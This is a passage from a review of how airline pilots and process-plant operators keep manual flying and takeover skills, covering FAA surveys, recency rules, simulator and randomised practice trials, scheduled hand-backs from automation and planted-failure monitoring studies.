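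In a public notice (FAA, 2020), the FAA proposed to survey operators about how they had responded to the advice in its 2017 alert. It had no other source for this information because airlines do not publish their operating policies. *Survey of Industry's Response to Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) 17007* (FAA, 2022), the agency's filing for approval, reached the White House's regulatory review office in January 2022. The FAA planned three questionnaires, for the people in charge of operations and standards, training, and safety, and expected 972 responses in all.

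MITRE, a research corporation, was to distribute the survey. The questionnaire for operations and standards staff covers whether the airline changed its policies, how long the changes took, what data it used to judge their effect, and whether it requires automation in some phases of flight. It has no question about how many minutes or flights pilots fly by hand, so even complete answers would not have given the FAA the figure that the auditors found missing. It is unclear whether the survey went ahead, and the FAA does not appear to have published any results.

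Sunjoo Advani, head of the firm International Development of Technology, presented results from a smaller, separate survey in a 2025 talk developed with Kathy Abbott of the FAA. The firm had asked training managers and chief pilots about hand-flying at their airlines. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade article, reports that 30 percent admitted having limited knowledge of their pilots' manual proficiency. All the European respondents claimed to have that knowledge, though Advani questioned some of their answers. Most respondents favoured practice in line operations but disagreed about whether any of it should be compulsory. The "crisis" in the headline is based on a small sample. The article gives the number of airlines as both 22 and 23, so 30 percent is about seven of them.

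In their comments, respondents reported that many airlines discourage or prohibit hand-flying in line operations, and that less experienced pilots practise less than experienced ones. They also described a fear of flight data monitoring, because a pilot who flies by hand is more likely to exceed the set limits and appear in the data.

Pilots' survey answers show that manual practice can be narrow. RASG-PA describes an International Air Transport Association survey with 5,650 respondents. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 62 percent said their airline did not allow and support hand-flying without limitations, while 70 percent said it did so within specific limits. Asked about their recent hand-flying, respondents from the region most often answered take-off and landing only (28 percent), and 1 percent answered cruise at high altitude. Such self-reports can mislead. The Inspector General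 cites a 2010 test of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80 percent of whom said they typically hand-flew below 10,000 feet. The pilots' average scores on basic instruments still fell short of the FAA's standard on every manoeuvre.

Flight recordings would be a better source than memory and could supply the count the auditors wanted. But pilots who expect to be punished over those recordings have a good reason to leave the autopilot on. RASG-PA recommends that airlines work to dispel this fear and accept more variation in the data from crews who are practising. It does not suggest how much more, although too little tolerance would discourage practice and too much could hide unsafe flying.

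### Rules with legal force

US airlines must train pilots in some hand-flying. The FAA's 2013 rule added manual exercises in slow flight, loss of reliable airspeed, instrument departures and arrivals, and recovery from upsets, stalls and bounced landings. Airlines had until 2019 to comply. The FAA also requires takeoffs and instrument approaches with a simulated engine failure. Crews must use a full flight simulator for exercises at the edge of the aircraft's normal range of flight. The FAA's list gives no altitude for the lost-airspeed exercise, which the copilots of flight 447 had practised only at low level.

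Under a separate rule, 14 CFR 121.439, an airline pilot may not serve without at least three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the preceding 90 days, as Gan and Gan summarise it. They mention no requirement to fly these by hand. Takeoffs always involve at least a little hand-flying, because US pilots may not use the autopilot below 500 feet on the climb unless the FAA has approved a lower height. Landings may involve none, since suitably equipped airliners can land automatically. Even a pilot who lands by hand could meet the minimum without hand-flying a whole arrival or navigating without the flight computer.

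The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules for reactor operators combine time on duty with tests. According to Gan and Gan, 10 CFR 55.53 and 55.59 require licensed operators to perform their functions on at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts (56 or 60 hours) each calendar quarter to keep active status. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of shift functions under supervision before resuming. Every licensee also takes an operating test each year, and requalification includes annual practice of specified abnormal events, in a simulator where necessary.

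| Rule or guidance | What it counts | How often | Who must do it | After a lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA alerts and circular | No set amount of hand-flying | "Periodically" for whole departures and arrivals | Airline pilots, at the captain's discretion | No penalty |
| EASA bulletin | No set amount of hand-flying | Each airline decides | Airline pilots, under the airline's policy | No penalty |
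| US airline training rules | Performance in listed manual exercises | No interval in the FAA's list | Airline pilots | Remedial training after a failed check |
| 14 CFR 121.439 | Events: three takeoffs and landings in the type | Within the preceding 90 days | Airline pilots | The pilot may not serve |
| 10 CFR 55.53 | Hours: seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts | Each calendar quarter | Reactor operators with active status | 40 supervised hours before resuming |
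| 10 CFR 55.59 | Tested performance, plus practice of abnormal events | Every year | All licensed reactor operators | Gan and Gan mention no specific consequence |

An operator can log many hours but few events, such as landings. In the month before the accident, the copilot flying Air France 447 logged more hours than a reactor operator needs in a quarter, but made only one landing. A reactor operator can likewise spend much of a shift monitoring automatic control. The shifts keep the operator familiar with the plant and its current condition, but practice in handling a failure has to come from the annual exercises.

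The FAA discourages quotas for hand-flying because it has no evidence for any particular number. The same objection would seem to apply to the minimums of three landings or seven shifts, unless those numbers have been tested against later performance. They may still be worth having, because even a somewhat arbitrary minimum prevents a pilot or reactor operator from going straight back to work after a year away, and it gives an inspector something definite to check. The aviation advice on hand-flying sets no minimum, so a pilot whose airline is reluctant to encourage it may get only the manual practice that the binding rules require.

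Gan and Gan argue that practice rules should ensure operators can detect errors well enough on their own until outside help can arrive. Counts of shifts and landings do not measure that ability. An annual operating test measures it better, provided that the test includes failures the operator has not rehearsed and the examiner switches off the automation that would be unavailable in a real failure.

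## Whether recurrent practice keeps takeover skill

Several simulator studies have found that airline pilots who have flown more in recent weeks tend to fly more accurately by hand. Showing that extra practice would improve pilots who have flown less is harder, because it takes a trial in which researchers give practice to some people, withhold it from the rest and test everyone later. Few such trials exist, and most of their participants know what to expect in the test.

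### Recent flying and accuracy by hand

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 pilots from one airline in a Boeing 737 simulator, shortly after their routine licence checks. Each pilot flew an approach by hand on raw data with one engine shut down. An examiner graded the handling, while the simulator recorded how far the aircraft strayed from its path and speed and how hard the pilot worked the controls. Examiners rated 78 percent of the pilots desirable and 22 percent tolerable but notably weaker, although none had failed the licence check. Two examiners scored 16 of the flights and agreed on 15, so the grades seem dependable. The weaker group's deviation from the runway's centre-line beam varied more than twice as much as the stronger group's.

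The pilots had flown an average of three manual approaches in the previous month, and some had flown none. Ebbatson found that accuracy depended significantly on recent manual flying, but not on the amount flown over a whole career. Recent flying affected speed control, among other things, and poor speed control is a cause of many accidents that involve manual flying. But the pilots reported their recent flying after the exercise, when they knew how it had gone. They had also just finished a simulator check, which gave them practice, so the gap between rusty and practised pilots may be wider on an ordinary day.

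Ebbatson expected a stronger effect among long-haul pilots, who land much less often. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared two extremes at a major European airline: 27 captains of long-haul Airbus A340s, who averaged 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, and 30 first officers on short-haul A320s, who averaged 16.6. The airline rostered nearly all of them at random so that confident pilots could not select themselves. After a missed approach, a scripted fault disabled the autopilot, and the pilot had to fly the second approach by hand on raw data.

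The captains' average error was more than twice the first officers' on both the centre-line beam and the descent beam. The reported effect sizes (r) were 0.73 and 0.74, where 0 means no difference between the groups. Licensing standards allow a deviation of one dot on the instrument's scale. Seven of the 27 captains exceeded that limit, compared with two of the 30 first officers. Chance alone would produce a gap in failures at least that wide about 7 percent of the time, so the difference in average accuracy is much better established than the difference in failures.

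The captains were also 20 years older on average, had left flight school much longer ago and flew an aircraft over four times as heavy. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, separated some of these factors by testing 126 pilots in four groups. Their sample appears to overlap with the earlier one, so the two results are not independent. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, a follow-up on the same flights, give the make-up of the groups:

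| Group | Pilots | Average age | Years since flight school | Landings in past 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-haul first officers | 39 | 30.1 | 5.8 | 16.1 |
| Long-haul first officers | 28 | 36.4 | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| Short-haul captains | 30 | 43.0 | 18.1 | 16.6 |
| Long-haul captains | 29 | 49.8 | 24.4 | 3.5 |

The two middle rows help separate the effect of recent practice from that of age and time since flight school. Short-haul captains were older than long-haul first officers and had left flight school six years earlier, but they landed about seven times as often. Haslbeck and Hoermann found that the division between short-haul and long-haul pilots was the strongest predictor of accuracy. It should have been a poor predictor if age or time since flight school were what mattered. They also found that recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying hours, hours on the aircraft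 type or time since flight school.

The difference between the groups may partly reflect the aircraft, because every long-haul pilot flew the A340 simulator and every short-haul pilot flew the A320. Airbus designs the two to handle alike, but they may still require different control movements. In the follow-up, Haslbeck and colleagues distinguished pilots who kept correcting small errors from those who let a small, steady error stand. On the descent beam, short-haul pilots mainly kept correcting in 78 percent of their segments, compared with 57 percent for long-haul pilots. Some of the long-haul pilots' extra deviation may therefore be a habit, or a sensible way to fly a heavier aircraft.

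### What the link leaves open

None of these studies changed how much anyone practised, so the correlation may arise partly because pilots who are good at hand-flying choose to do it more often. If so, an airline that required its reluctant pilots to hand-fly might see a smaller improvement than the correlation suggests. It might also see a larger one, since those pilots may have the most to regain.

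This matters less for the comparison of fleets, because the route network largely determines how often a pilot lands. But the pilots' training also differed. According to Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, the first officers' last two simulator sessions had included manual flying, while the captains' had focused on executive decisions. The first officers' advantage could have come from their daily flying, from those two sessions or from both. An airline would need to know which before deciding whether to change its rosters or its simulator programme.

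Another difficulty is that the short-haul pilots' extra practice far exceeded what a long-haul airline could add. They made about 13 more landings a month than long-haul pilots, and each landing also involved planning a descent, managing speed and judging the runway by eye. A long-haul airline might manage one extra hand-flown approach a month, and the comparison does not show how much that would help. Simulator sessions at the usual frequency did not eliminate the difference either. All the pilots in the 2014 study had four simulator events a year, and a quarter of the long-haul captains still exceeded the licensing limits.

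### Trials that assigned practice

*Effectiveness of Personal Computers to Meet Recency of Experience Requirements* (Taylor, Talleur and colleagues, 2003) reports the most informative aviation trial. US pilots who fly on instruments must complete six instrument approaches, among other tasks, every six months to stay current. The trial tested whether a desktop computer with flight controls could serve for this practice. The 106 instrument-rated volunteers, whose average age was 50, agreed to do no other instrument flying for six months. Everyone took a proficiency check in a light single-engine aeroplane at the start and end.

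In between, three of the four groups had two practice sessions of about 1.8 hours, one at two months and one at four. They practised in the aeroplane, in an approved ground training device or on the computer. Each session contained three instrument approaches, a holding pattern and some radio navigation. The fourth group had no practice. The researchers assigned participants to groups at random, then adjusted the groups to spread those who had passed the first check evenly. They tried to keep the examiners from knowing who had practised.

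| Practice | Pilots | Passed first check | Passed second check | Failed, then passed | Passed, then failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 26 | 11 | 12 | 5 | 4 |
| Ground training device | 27 | 13 | 19 | 8 | 2 |
| Desktop computer | 27 | 11 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| None | 26 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

In the second check, 59 percent of the computer group passed, compared with 31 percent of those who had not practised. The difference is statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a true advantage of anywhere from about 3 to 54 percentage points. The group that used the ground training device did best, with 70 percent passing. In their journal article on the trial, *Personal Computer Aviation Training Devices*, Talleur, Bradshaw and colleagues (2003) also conclude that practice on either device was better than no practice and at least as good as practice in the aeroplane.

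Pilots who practised in the real aeroplane hardly improved, and their 46 percent pass rate is not clearly better than the 31 percent of the group without practice. Taken together, the three practice groups did better than the group without practice, but most of the difference came from the two groups that used ground-based devices. The researchers found no significant difference between the three forms of practice, so the aeroplane group's poor result may be due to chance.

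The pilots without practice did not lose much skill either. Ten of them passed the first check and eight passed the second, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Most of the final gap arose because pilots in the device groups improved, which looks more like further training than like preserving a fading skill. Individual differences also mattered more than practice. Across all groups, 70 percent of pilots got the same result on both checks, and the first result predicted the second better than anything that happened in between. Although the trial lasted six months, the pilots who practised had their last session about two months before the final check, so their retention was tested over a shorter interval than that of the others, who had gone the full six months.

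The best evidence on process control comes from three experiments with students. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) taught 240 participants, 80 per experiment, to start up a simulated waste-water plant. Participants had to carry out the steps correctly and at the right times to produce purified gas. In one experiment, the steps always came in the same order. In another, participants had to choose between two endings according to a temperature reading. In the third, they had to run a second, shorter procedure alongside the first.

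Participants trained for two hours. A week later, three-quarters of them had a refresher of about 30 minutes, which took one of three forms. The practice group started up the plant four times with the manual available. The skill-test group started it up once, alone and without a manual, after being told that a small town's water supply depended on them. The rehearsal group did exercises on the procedure, such as putting the steps in order and finding errors, without operating the plant. Everyone took a final test one or two weeks after the refresher (the paper gives both figures). The table shows the average output in litres at the end of training and at the final test.

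| Refresher | Fixed sequence | Choice of two endings | Two procedures at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 329, then 207 | 378, then 106 | 435, then 294 |
| Skill test | 363, then 135 | 407, then 160 | 481, then 159 |
| Rehearsal without the plant | misprinted, then 113 | 351, then 1 | 469, then 157 |
| None | 337, then 83 | 396, then 19 | 490, then 44 |

The paper misprints that group's output, giving its start-up time instead. The falls also look steeper than they were because the first figure is each person's best of four attempts and the second is a single attempt. The comparison between groups is still fair.

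Taken together, the refreshers significantly raised output and reduced mistakes in the first and third experiments. In the second, where operators had to choose an ending, neither effect was significant, mainly because rehearsal without the plant did almost nothing. Operators who had practised made about 35 percent of the possible mistakes, compared with 67 percent in the group without a refresher, but they still produced little more than a quarter of their earlier output.

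Frank and Kluge also examined whether taking a test preserves a skill better than further practice, as research on classroom learning suggests. Testing was no better, and practice was better on several measures. However, the practice group ran the procedure four times and the skill-test group only once, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the number of runs.

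*Counteracting skill decay* (Kluge and Frank, 2014) reports two earlier experiments, each with 68 people, that used the same kind of task and reached a compatible result. Practising the start-up and demonstrating it when asked both preserved the skill, although demonstration involved a higher mental workload. After mental rehearsal or a test of procedural knowledge, people still knew the procedure but were moderately worse at carrying it out, so a trainee might pass a written test after such a refresher and still be unable to start the plant.

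Studies in real plants have so far been small. *What should I do now?* describes two in the chemical industry. In one, 24 trainee technicians refreshed their emergency skills in virtual reality, then made fewer errors and responded faster. In the other, 45 people took part in short game-like sessions on teamwork during their normal work, and assessors saw more of the desired behaviour afterwards than before. A before-and-after comparison like the second can't rule out that people improved only because they knew what the assessors were looking for.

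Airlines have the pilots, simulators and records to run a much better trial. They could randomly assign crews to different gaps between simulator sessions and grade every crew on the same unfamiliar failure. No airline appears to have published such a trial, so the usual intervals for recurrent training rest on custom and judgement.

### What carries over to a takeover

A demanding session can exercise a pilot's manual flying but not the decision to take over. The exercise in Ebbatson's thesis is a good example because an airline could easily use it for training. The examiner tells the crew that the right engine is shut down and that they will have no autopilot, flight director or automatic thrust. They can assume the engine checklists are complete. They study the charts and brief the approach while the simulator is frozen. The simulator then holds its position over the ground, and the approach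 begins only after the pilot has got used to the uneven thrust and says so. The pilot has to follow the beams in a crosswind and climb away when no runway appears at the decision height.

This is hard flying, and it separated strong pilots from weak ones. But before it began, the examiner had detected the failure, identified the failed engine and decided that the pilot should fly by hand. The only decision left to the pilot was whether to land, and that was easier for the second pilot to take a turn, who had just watched a colleague fly the same approach and find no runway.

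To train the decision as well, the instructor could start on an ordinary descent with the autopilot on and make one airspeed display drift slowly away from the others. The crew would have to notice the disagreement, work out which display was right, decide whether to disconnect the autopilot and then fly the aircraft, perhaps with the descent already going wrong. The instructor would record when they noticed the fault, what they checked and how accurately they flew. The Boeing 747 pilots whom Casner and colleagues tested had the most trouble with the steps that come before the hand-flying, so the session would be worth having even if the hand-flying were fairly easy.

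Frank and Kluge's results suggest the same, though only for novices. Their practice group retained the smallest share of its output on the task that required a choice, and exercises away from the plant did not help with that task. Someone who needs to decide how to proceed based on the state of the process probably has to practise with a process that changes state.

Expert pilots whom Ebbatson interviewed described hand-flying as largely prediction. They relied on a mental model of how the aircraft would respond, which left them spare attention for other things. In his main study, none of his measures separated the weaker pilots from the stronger when they flew straight and level. The differences emerged on the approach, where height, speed and configuration change together. Ten minutes of level hand-flying may be poor practice as well as a poor test of skill, because it puts little strain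 on the pilot's mental model.

Similar reasoning favours practising on raw data instead of with the flight director, although none of the trials compared the two. The case for raw-data practice rests on the errors of pilots who seldom do it and on the fact that a failure may make the flight director unavailable.

Pilots also need to practise the switch to manual control. The FAA's committee on airline training advised in *Recommendation 16-9* (2016) that the basic skills of manual flight include knowing which steps to take and how the displays change as the crew switches off each layer of automation. The committee wanted training to progress from basic manoeuvres to complicated approaches and then to situations that no checklist covers. It also listed being able to startle or surprise trainees among the skills that instructors need.

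The trials provide the least evidence on unexpected takeovers. None of the eight experiments described above appears to have measured one months after the last practice. Taylor and colleagues came closest to that interval, testing pilots after about two months, but the test was a scheduled standard check. Frank and Kluge waited a week or two and then asked people to start the plant. Haslbeck and Kirchner, who did not assign practice, included a sudden loss of the autopilot in their scenario. However, they began measuring only once the pilot had intercepted the centre-line beam, so their scores leave out the first moments of the takeover.

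The trial by Taylor and colleagues included one small test of whether rehearsing a failure helps. The practice groups flew a partial-panel approach, without some of the usual instruments, in their second session. The final check two months later also included one, and pilots who had rehearsed it were no more likely to pass that part than those who had not. With about 26 pilots per group, a modest benefit could have gone undetected, but a single rehearsal clearly did not make the pilots proficient.

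How well practice on the ground carries over to a real aircraft depends partly on what the person already knows. In an earlier experiment that Taylor and colleagues recount, students who learned instrument flying partly on a desktop device saved 1.5 hours in the aeroplane for every ten hours on the device. They saved more on new tasks than on those they were reviewing, which suggests that the device may help less in refresher training. More device time did not always help, because when the team later compared 5, 10 and 15 hours, the 10-hour group needed the fewest attempts in the aeroplane on five of the eight tasks.

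Passing a check in a simulator can also give a misleading picture of a pilot's skill in the aeroplane. In the 2003 trial, 59 of the pilots had been out of currency for more than a year and had to retrain and pass a proficiency check in a ground simulator before they could join. Only 22 of them (37 percent) then passed the first check in the aeroplane, and the researchers doubted that the simulator was suitable for such checks. But the aeroplane check may have been harder for everyone. Of the 32 pilots who were current when they applied, only 14 (44 percent) passed it. Few of the volunteers had flown this type of aeroplane before, and many had trouble with the precision approach, which the rules did not require them to practise.

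In a later trial, Taylor, Talleur and colleagues (2005), in *The Effectiveness of a Personal Computer Aviation Training Device*, compared pilots checked on a desktop device, in a ground training device or in an aeroplane. They found no significant difference and called this compelling evidence for allowing checks on the desktop device. The evidence is weaker than they claimed, because to show that the checks are interchangeable, they would have to set the largest acceptable difference in advance and then rule out anything larger.

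### Practising with passengers aboard

Hand-flying on scheduled flights lets pilots practise in real weather and traffic with the handling of the real aircraft, but their mistakes have real consequences. Ebbatson's thesis opens with an Airbus A321 returning to East Midlands airport in fairly benign weather. The pilots chose to fly the approach by hand with the flight director on. Because they had not selected its approach mode, it did not prompt them to descend, and the aircraft ended up slightly high. They then switched the flight director off and continued on raw data. The error was small enough to correct, but the pilot could not settle the aircraft on the beam and let the speed fall too far. The aircraft landed heavily, nose high, and struck its tail on the runway, suffering substantial structural damage.

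British investigators named inadequate manual flying skill as a significant factor, and Ebbatson found many similar events in recent UK reports. The accident supports both sides of the argument, because it probably would not have happened if the crew had left the automation on, but a slightly high approach in decent weather would have been routine if the pilot had practised more. It began with a missed mode selection rather than poor handling, and the pilots moved to raw data only after the approach had started to go wrong. Crews who mean to practise on raw data would do better to set that up beforehand, while they have time.

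Simple arithmetic shows how small the added risk has to be. Suppose that crews fly n practice approaches for every real takeover, that each one adds an accident risk of h, and that the practice lowers the chance of a takeover ending in an accident by b. Practice in service then prevents more accidents than it causes only if

h < b / n

If a real takeover happens once in 100,000 flights and crews practise on one flight in ten, n is 10,000. If practice cuts the failure rate in takeovers from 5 percent to 4 percent, b is 0.01. Practice must then add less than one accident per million practice approaches. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the precision required. A simulator study with a hundred pilots cannot estimate b that closely, and an airline would need many millions of approaches to measure h from accidents alone.

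The FAA's committee wanted a risk assessment from airlines but supplied no incident rates for it. Airlines could get a substitute for h from recorded flight data by comparing how often hand-flown and automated approaches become unstable. They would have to account for captains choosing easy conditions for practice, which makes hand-flying look safer than it would be under a fixed quota. They would also have to separate practice from flights on which a fault forced the crew to fly by hand.

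A firm cut-off height reduces the risk. The airline where Haslbeck and his colleagues worked required approaches to be stable by 1,000 feet above the ground. With such a rule, a crew knows at what height to abandon a practice approach that is going badly, instead of trying to rescue it close to the runway, as the A321 pilot did.

Ground practice carries no such risk and can be cheap. In 2003, Taylor and colleagues put the cost of a desktop device with controls and an instructor's monitor at under $7,000. Pilots who used one did at least as well as those who practised in the aeroplane, which favours desktop devices for procedures and navigation. The FAA's committee recommended a full flight simulator for crosswind landings and recovery from an approaching stall, where the feel and motion of the aircraft matter more.

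Haslbeck and Hoermann suggest that airlines could also give long-haul pilots more practice by letting them fly both fleets or move between long-haul and short-haul work more often. The pilots would get their landings on ordinary flights, without having to switch off automation just to practice. An airline that introduced the change for some pilots before others could test whether the extra landings improve their flying by comparing both groups in the same simulator on the same day.

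## Scheduled returns to manual control during operation

Briefly returning control to the operator is meant to help them notice automation failures sooner during the same shift, whereas giving airline pilots extra landings is meant to preserve a skill for months. Most of the direct evidence on these brief returns, which last a few minutes, comes from a laboratory at the Catholic University of America, where researchers tested the idea in the early 1990s on people flying a simple simulation on a desktop computer.

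### How a few minutes by hand could help

An operator can go a long time without checking an automated task's displays, because usually nothing goes wrong. An operator who does the task by hand has to keep checking them, and the habit may last for a while after the automation takes the task back.

The operator may also regain an understanding of what the system is doing. After ten minutes of working a set of fuel pumps, an operator knows which tank drains fastest and which pump keeps failing, and is therefore more likely to notice a later reading that doesn't fit. Manual work may also correct the operator's trust in the automation. Someone who has just dealt with several malfunctions knows how many the automation has to catch, which is easy to forget after forty uneventful minutes of assuming that nothing goes wrong.

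These explanations suggest different remedies. If the habit of looking matters most, a designer could maintain it with artificial faults while leaving the automation in control. If trust is the problem, showing operators a record of the automation's mistakes might be enough. But an operator who has lost the mental picture probably has to work the controls to get it back.

### Missed failures under steady automation

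Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured how well people catch an automated system's failures while they are busy with other work. Forty people flew a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while software watched the engines for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. For some participants, the software caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose software had constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than those whose software varied.

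The engine task was easy. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues, 1991) describes a version with four gauges showing the temperature and pressure of two engines. Each pointer normally hovers near the centre. When one moves away, the operator presses the key for that gauge. If the operator doesn't respond, the fault clears after ten seconds.

A conference paper from the same laboratory, which Morrison (1993) included in *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, gives figures for the loss. People detected over 75 percent of malfunctions when they did the engine task by hand, but only about 32 percent of those the software missed. The drop was smaller for experienced pilots, from about 70 percent to about 55 percent, but only eight took part.

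When people had only the engines to watch, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. Evidently they could watch a gauge for half an hour, but when they had other tasks, they attended to the ones they had to do manually. Bainbridge described a different limit, in which attention fails because so little happens. A hand-back to manual control makes the neglected task require a response too, so it may help a busy operator more than one whose only job is to watch.

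### The ten-minute hand-back

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested a temporary return to manual control as a remedy. Participants flew the same kind of simulation for three 30-minute sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while the software handled the engine task. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes and then returned it to the software. In a second group, only participants whose monitoring had fallen short of a set standard did this. Control groups left the engine task to the software throughout.

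All groups detected few failures in their first 40 minutes with the automation. After the hand-back, both treated groups detected significantly more than before, and the researchers concluded that either method improves monitoring.

The 1993 conference paper describes what appears to be the same design, with 18 participants who were not pilots. The 90 minutes consisted of nine ten-minute blocks, with the return to manual control in the fifth. Detection of failures averaged about 35 percent over the first four blocks. The paper describes the benefit as "averaging about 62%", which could mean that participants detected 62 percent of failures after the return or that their detection rate rose by 62 percent, to about 57 percent.

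| Participants | Engine task by hand | Automated, before any hand-back | Automated, after a ten-minute hand-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonpilots in the earlier experiment | Over 75% | About 32% | Not tested |
| Experienced pilots in the earlier comparison | About 70% | About 55% | Not tested |
| Nonpilots in the hand-back experiment | Not reported | About 35% | About 57% or 62% |

On either reading, the gain is more than 20 percentage points, which is large for ten minutes' work. But people still missed more than a third of the failures and did worse than the earlier participants who had done the task by hand.

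The gain tended to fade over the remaining four blocks, or 40 minutes of automated running. The researchers then gave another group of nonpilots two hand-backs, in the fifth and eighth blocks. Detection improved after the hand-backs and was significantly better overall than before the first one. Experienced pilots also benefited from a single hand-back compared with a control group.

The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. An overview in the same 1993 collection describes 40 minutes of automation, ten of manual control and another 40 of automation. It reports that the manual period restored detection to about its starting level, after which it declined as fast as before. If so, detection would have been much the same in both automated periods, and the average could not have risen from 35 percent to around 60. The groups were also small, with six people in each if the 18 were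 split evenly. Only a large difference reaches statistical significance in such small groups, so a significant result can easily exaggerate the true effect.

The experiment may also have compared the two rules for returning manual control poorly. In a related experiment in the collection, operators had to reach a detection rate of 57 percent to keep the automation. If the researchers used a similar standard here, nearly everyone in the second group would have failed it, and both groups would have been treated almost the same.

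The conference paper gives detection rates but no false-alarm rates, so it is unclear whether participants got better at telling a failure from normal fluctuation after the hand-back or only became more willing to press a key. The sensitivity index would distinguish between these possibilities.

The ten-minute hand-back also gave participants practice at the skill they were then tested on, detecting engine faults, because "manual control" of the engine task meant spotting a stray pointer and pressing a key. The result doesn't show that ten minutes of steering would help someone notice a fault in the autopilot. The overview reports some improvement in monitoring whichever of the three tasks the software handled, with apparently more for fuel management, where the operator has to work out what a change means.

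### Later tests

In *Effects Of Display And Task Features On System Monitoring Performance*, Stader, Leavens and colleagues (2013) tested a scheduled return to manual control again, with 60 participants. Four groups did the engine task by hand for a period in the middle of the experiment, using either the original software or its successor, on either an old cathode-ray screen or a flat screen. A fifth group used the original software on a cathode-ray screen and had no manual period. The manual period had no significant effect.

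The control group was probably small, so a moderate benefit from hand-backs could have gone undetected. The result is still awkward because Mustapha Mouloua worked on both this experiment and the one published in 1996, so the later team presumably knew the original method well, and it had brought back the old type of screen. Detection did differ significantly between the two versions of the software. Although that comparison drew on more people, it suggests that a designer might gain as much from improving the display as from scheduling hand-backs.

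In another experiment in Morrison's collection, monitoring improved after a brief return to manual control and stayed better for several ten-minute blocks. The analysis was preliminary and used incomplete data. All three groups were eligible for a return to manual control, so the experiment can't show how people would have performed without one.

In *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, Kaber and Endsley (2004) studied longer cycles. Participants worked on a changing control task while monitoring a gauge. A computer helped with the control task for 20, 40 or 60 percent of the time, and participants did it by hand for the rest. The researchers compared these schedules with fully manual and fully automated control, and varied how much of the task the computer took on, from a low level of help to full automation. *The effect of level of automation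 and adaptive automation on performance*, which seems to describe the same experiment, reports 30 participants.

Performance on the control task and situation awareness both depended mainly on how much the computer took on. Performance was best with a low level of help, and awareness was best with intermediate levels. The schedule had little effect on either, but it had more effect on workload and on how well people monitored the gauge. They monitored it better when the computer ran the control task for more of the time.

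The gauge was a separate task, not a check on the automation, so this does not contradict the 1996 result. It does show a drawback of returning a task to manual control, because an operator who spends more time on one task by hand has less attention for the others. Designers also cannot simply combine the best level of help with the best schedule, because the level that gave the best overall performance did so on a different schedule from the one that was best on average.

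### Manual driving between automated spells

Drivers of partly automated cars may have nothing to do but watch, which is the opposite of the problem people faced in the flight simulation. Even with no other task, they get worse at detecting hazards within a 40-minute simulated drive. A few minutes of steering would give them a reason to look at the road.

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, compared two ways of timing the return of control in a driving simulator. The automation switched off either at regular intervals or when drivers had looked away from the road for too long. With regular intervals, drivers looked at the centre of the road more steadily after the switch and, about ten seconds later, steered more steadily too. In both conditions, they needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane.

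The regular switches were predictable, which seems to have helped. A driver who knows when the next manual spell is due can prepare for it, but a real failure comes without warning. The experiment also compared two kinds of switch with each other, so it provides little evidence on whether a driver who has just spent five minutes steering is more likely to notice when the automation later lets the car drift out of its lane. Testing that would require one group with manual spells and another with continuous automation, both exposed to the same unannounced failure some time after the first group's last manual spell.

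At 110 km/h, a car travels more than a kilometre in those 35 to 40 seconds, so a planned hand-back needs a clear stretch of road. A system that returns control because the driver has stopped paying attention does so when the driver is least ready.

### Planted failures

Designers can also give people more faults to find without changing who has control. The experiment with varying reliability supports this indirectly, because people monitored the software better when its reliability kept changing. The overview in Morrison's collection similarly suggests varying the rate of significant events in a monitoring task.

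Merely expecting a check may help people monitor automation. In the 1991 experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had participants silently count small irregularities in the automated task, and asked for the count after only two of the four 30-minute cycles, chosen at random. Participants reported about 30 percent of the irregularities after the first cycle and nearly 60 percent after the fourth. The researchers thought participants had probably watched more closely because they might be asked. However, the totals don't show which irregularities participants saw, and some of the increase could be guesswork.

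Airport security routinely uses planted failures. Threat image projection is software that adds an image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray picture of a real passenger's bag. After the screener flags the bag or lets it pass, the software shows whether they caught or missed the artificial threat. Screeners therefore see far more threats than they would in real luggage and get immediate feedback on each. The records can also be used to measure how well screeners detect threats.

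More frequent targets change how people search, partly by making them readier to respond. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that people miss many more targets when targets are rare. They attributed this to a higher threshold for reporting a target, not to lower sensitivity. Brief bursts of retraining with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a lower threshold when targets became rare again. This resembles a hand-back, because a short period of intense practice improved the watch that followed. Some of the benefit of planted threats may therefore come with extra false alarms.

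Trainers can expose operators to failures before they start work. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated process with software that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced wrong diagnoses during training checked the software's advice more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could be wrong. The researchers cautioned that such training might not completely prevent people from following wrong advice. The training changed how people first used the software, and the effect might wear off if the software then ran for months without an error.

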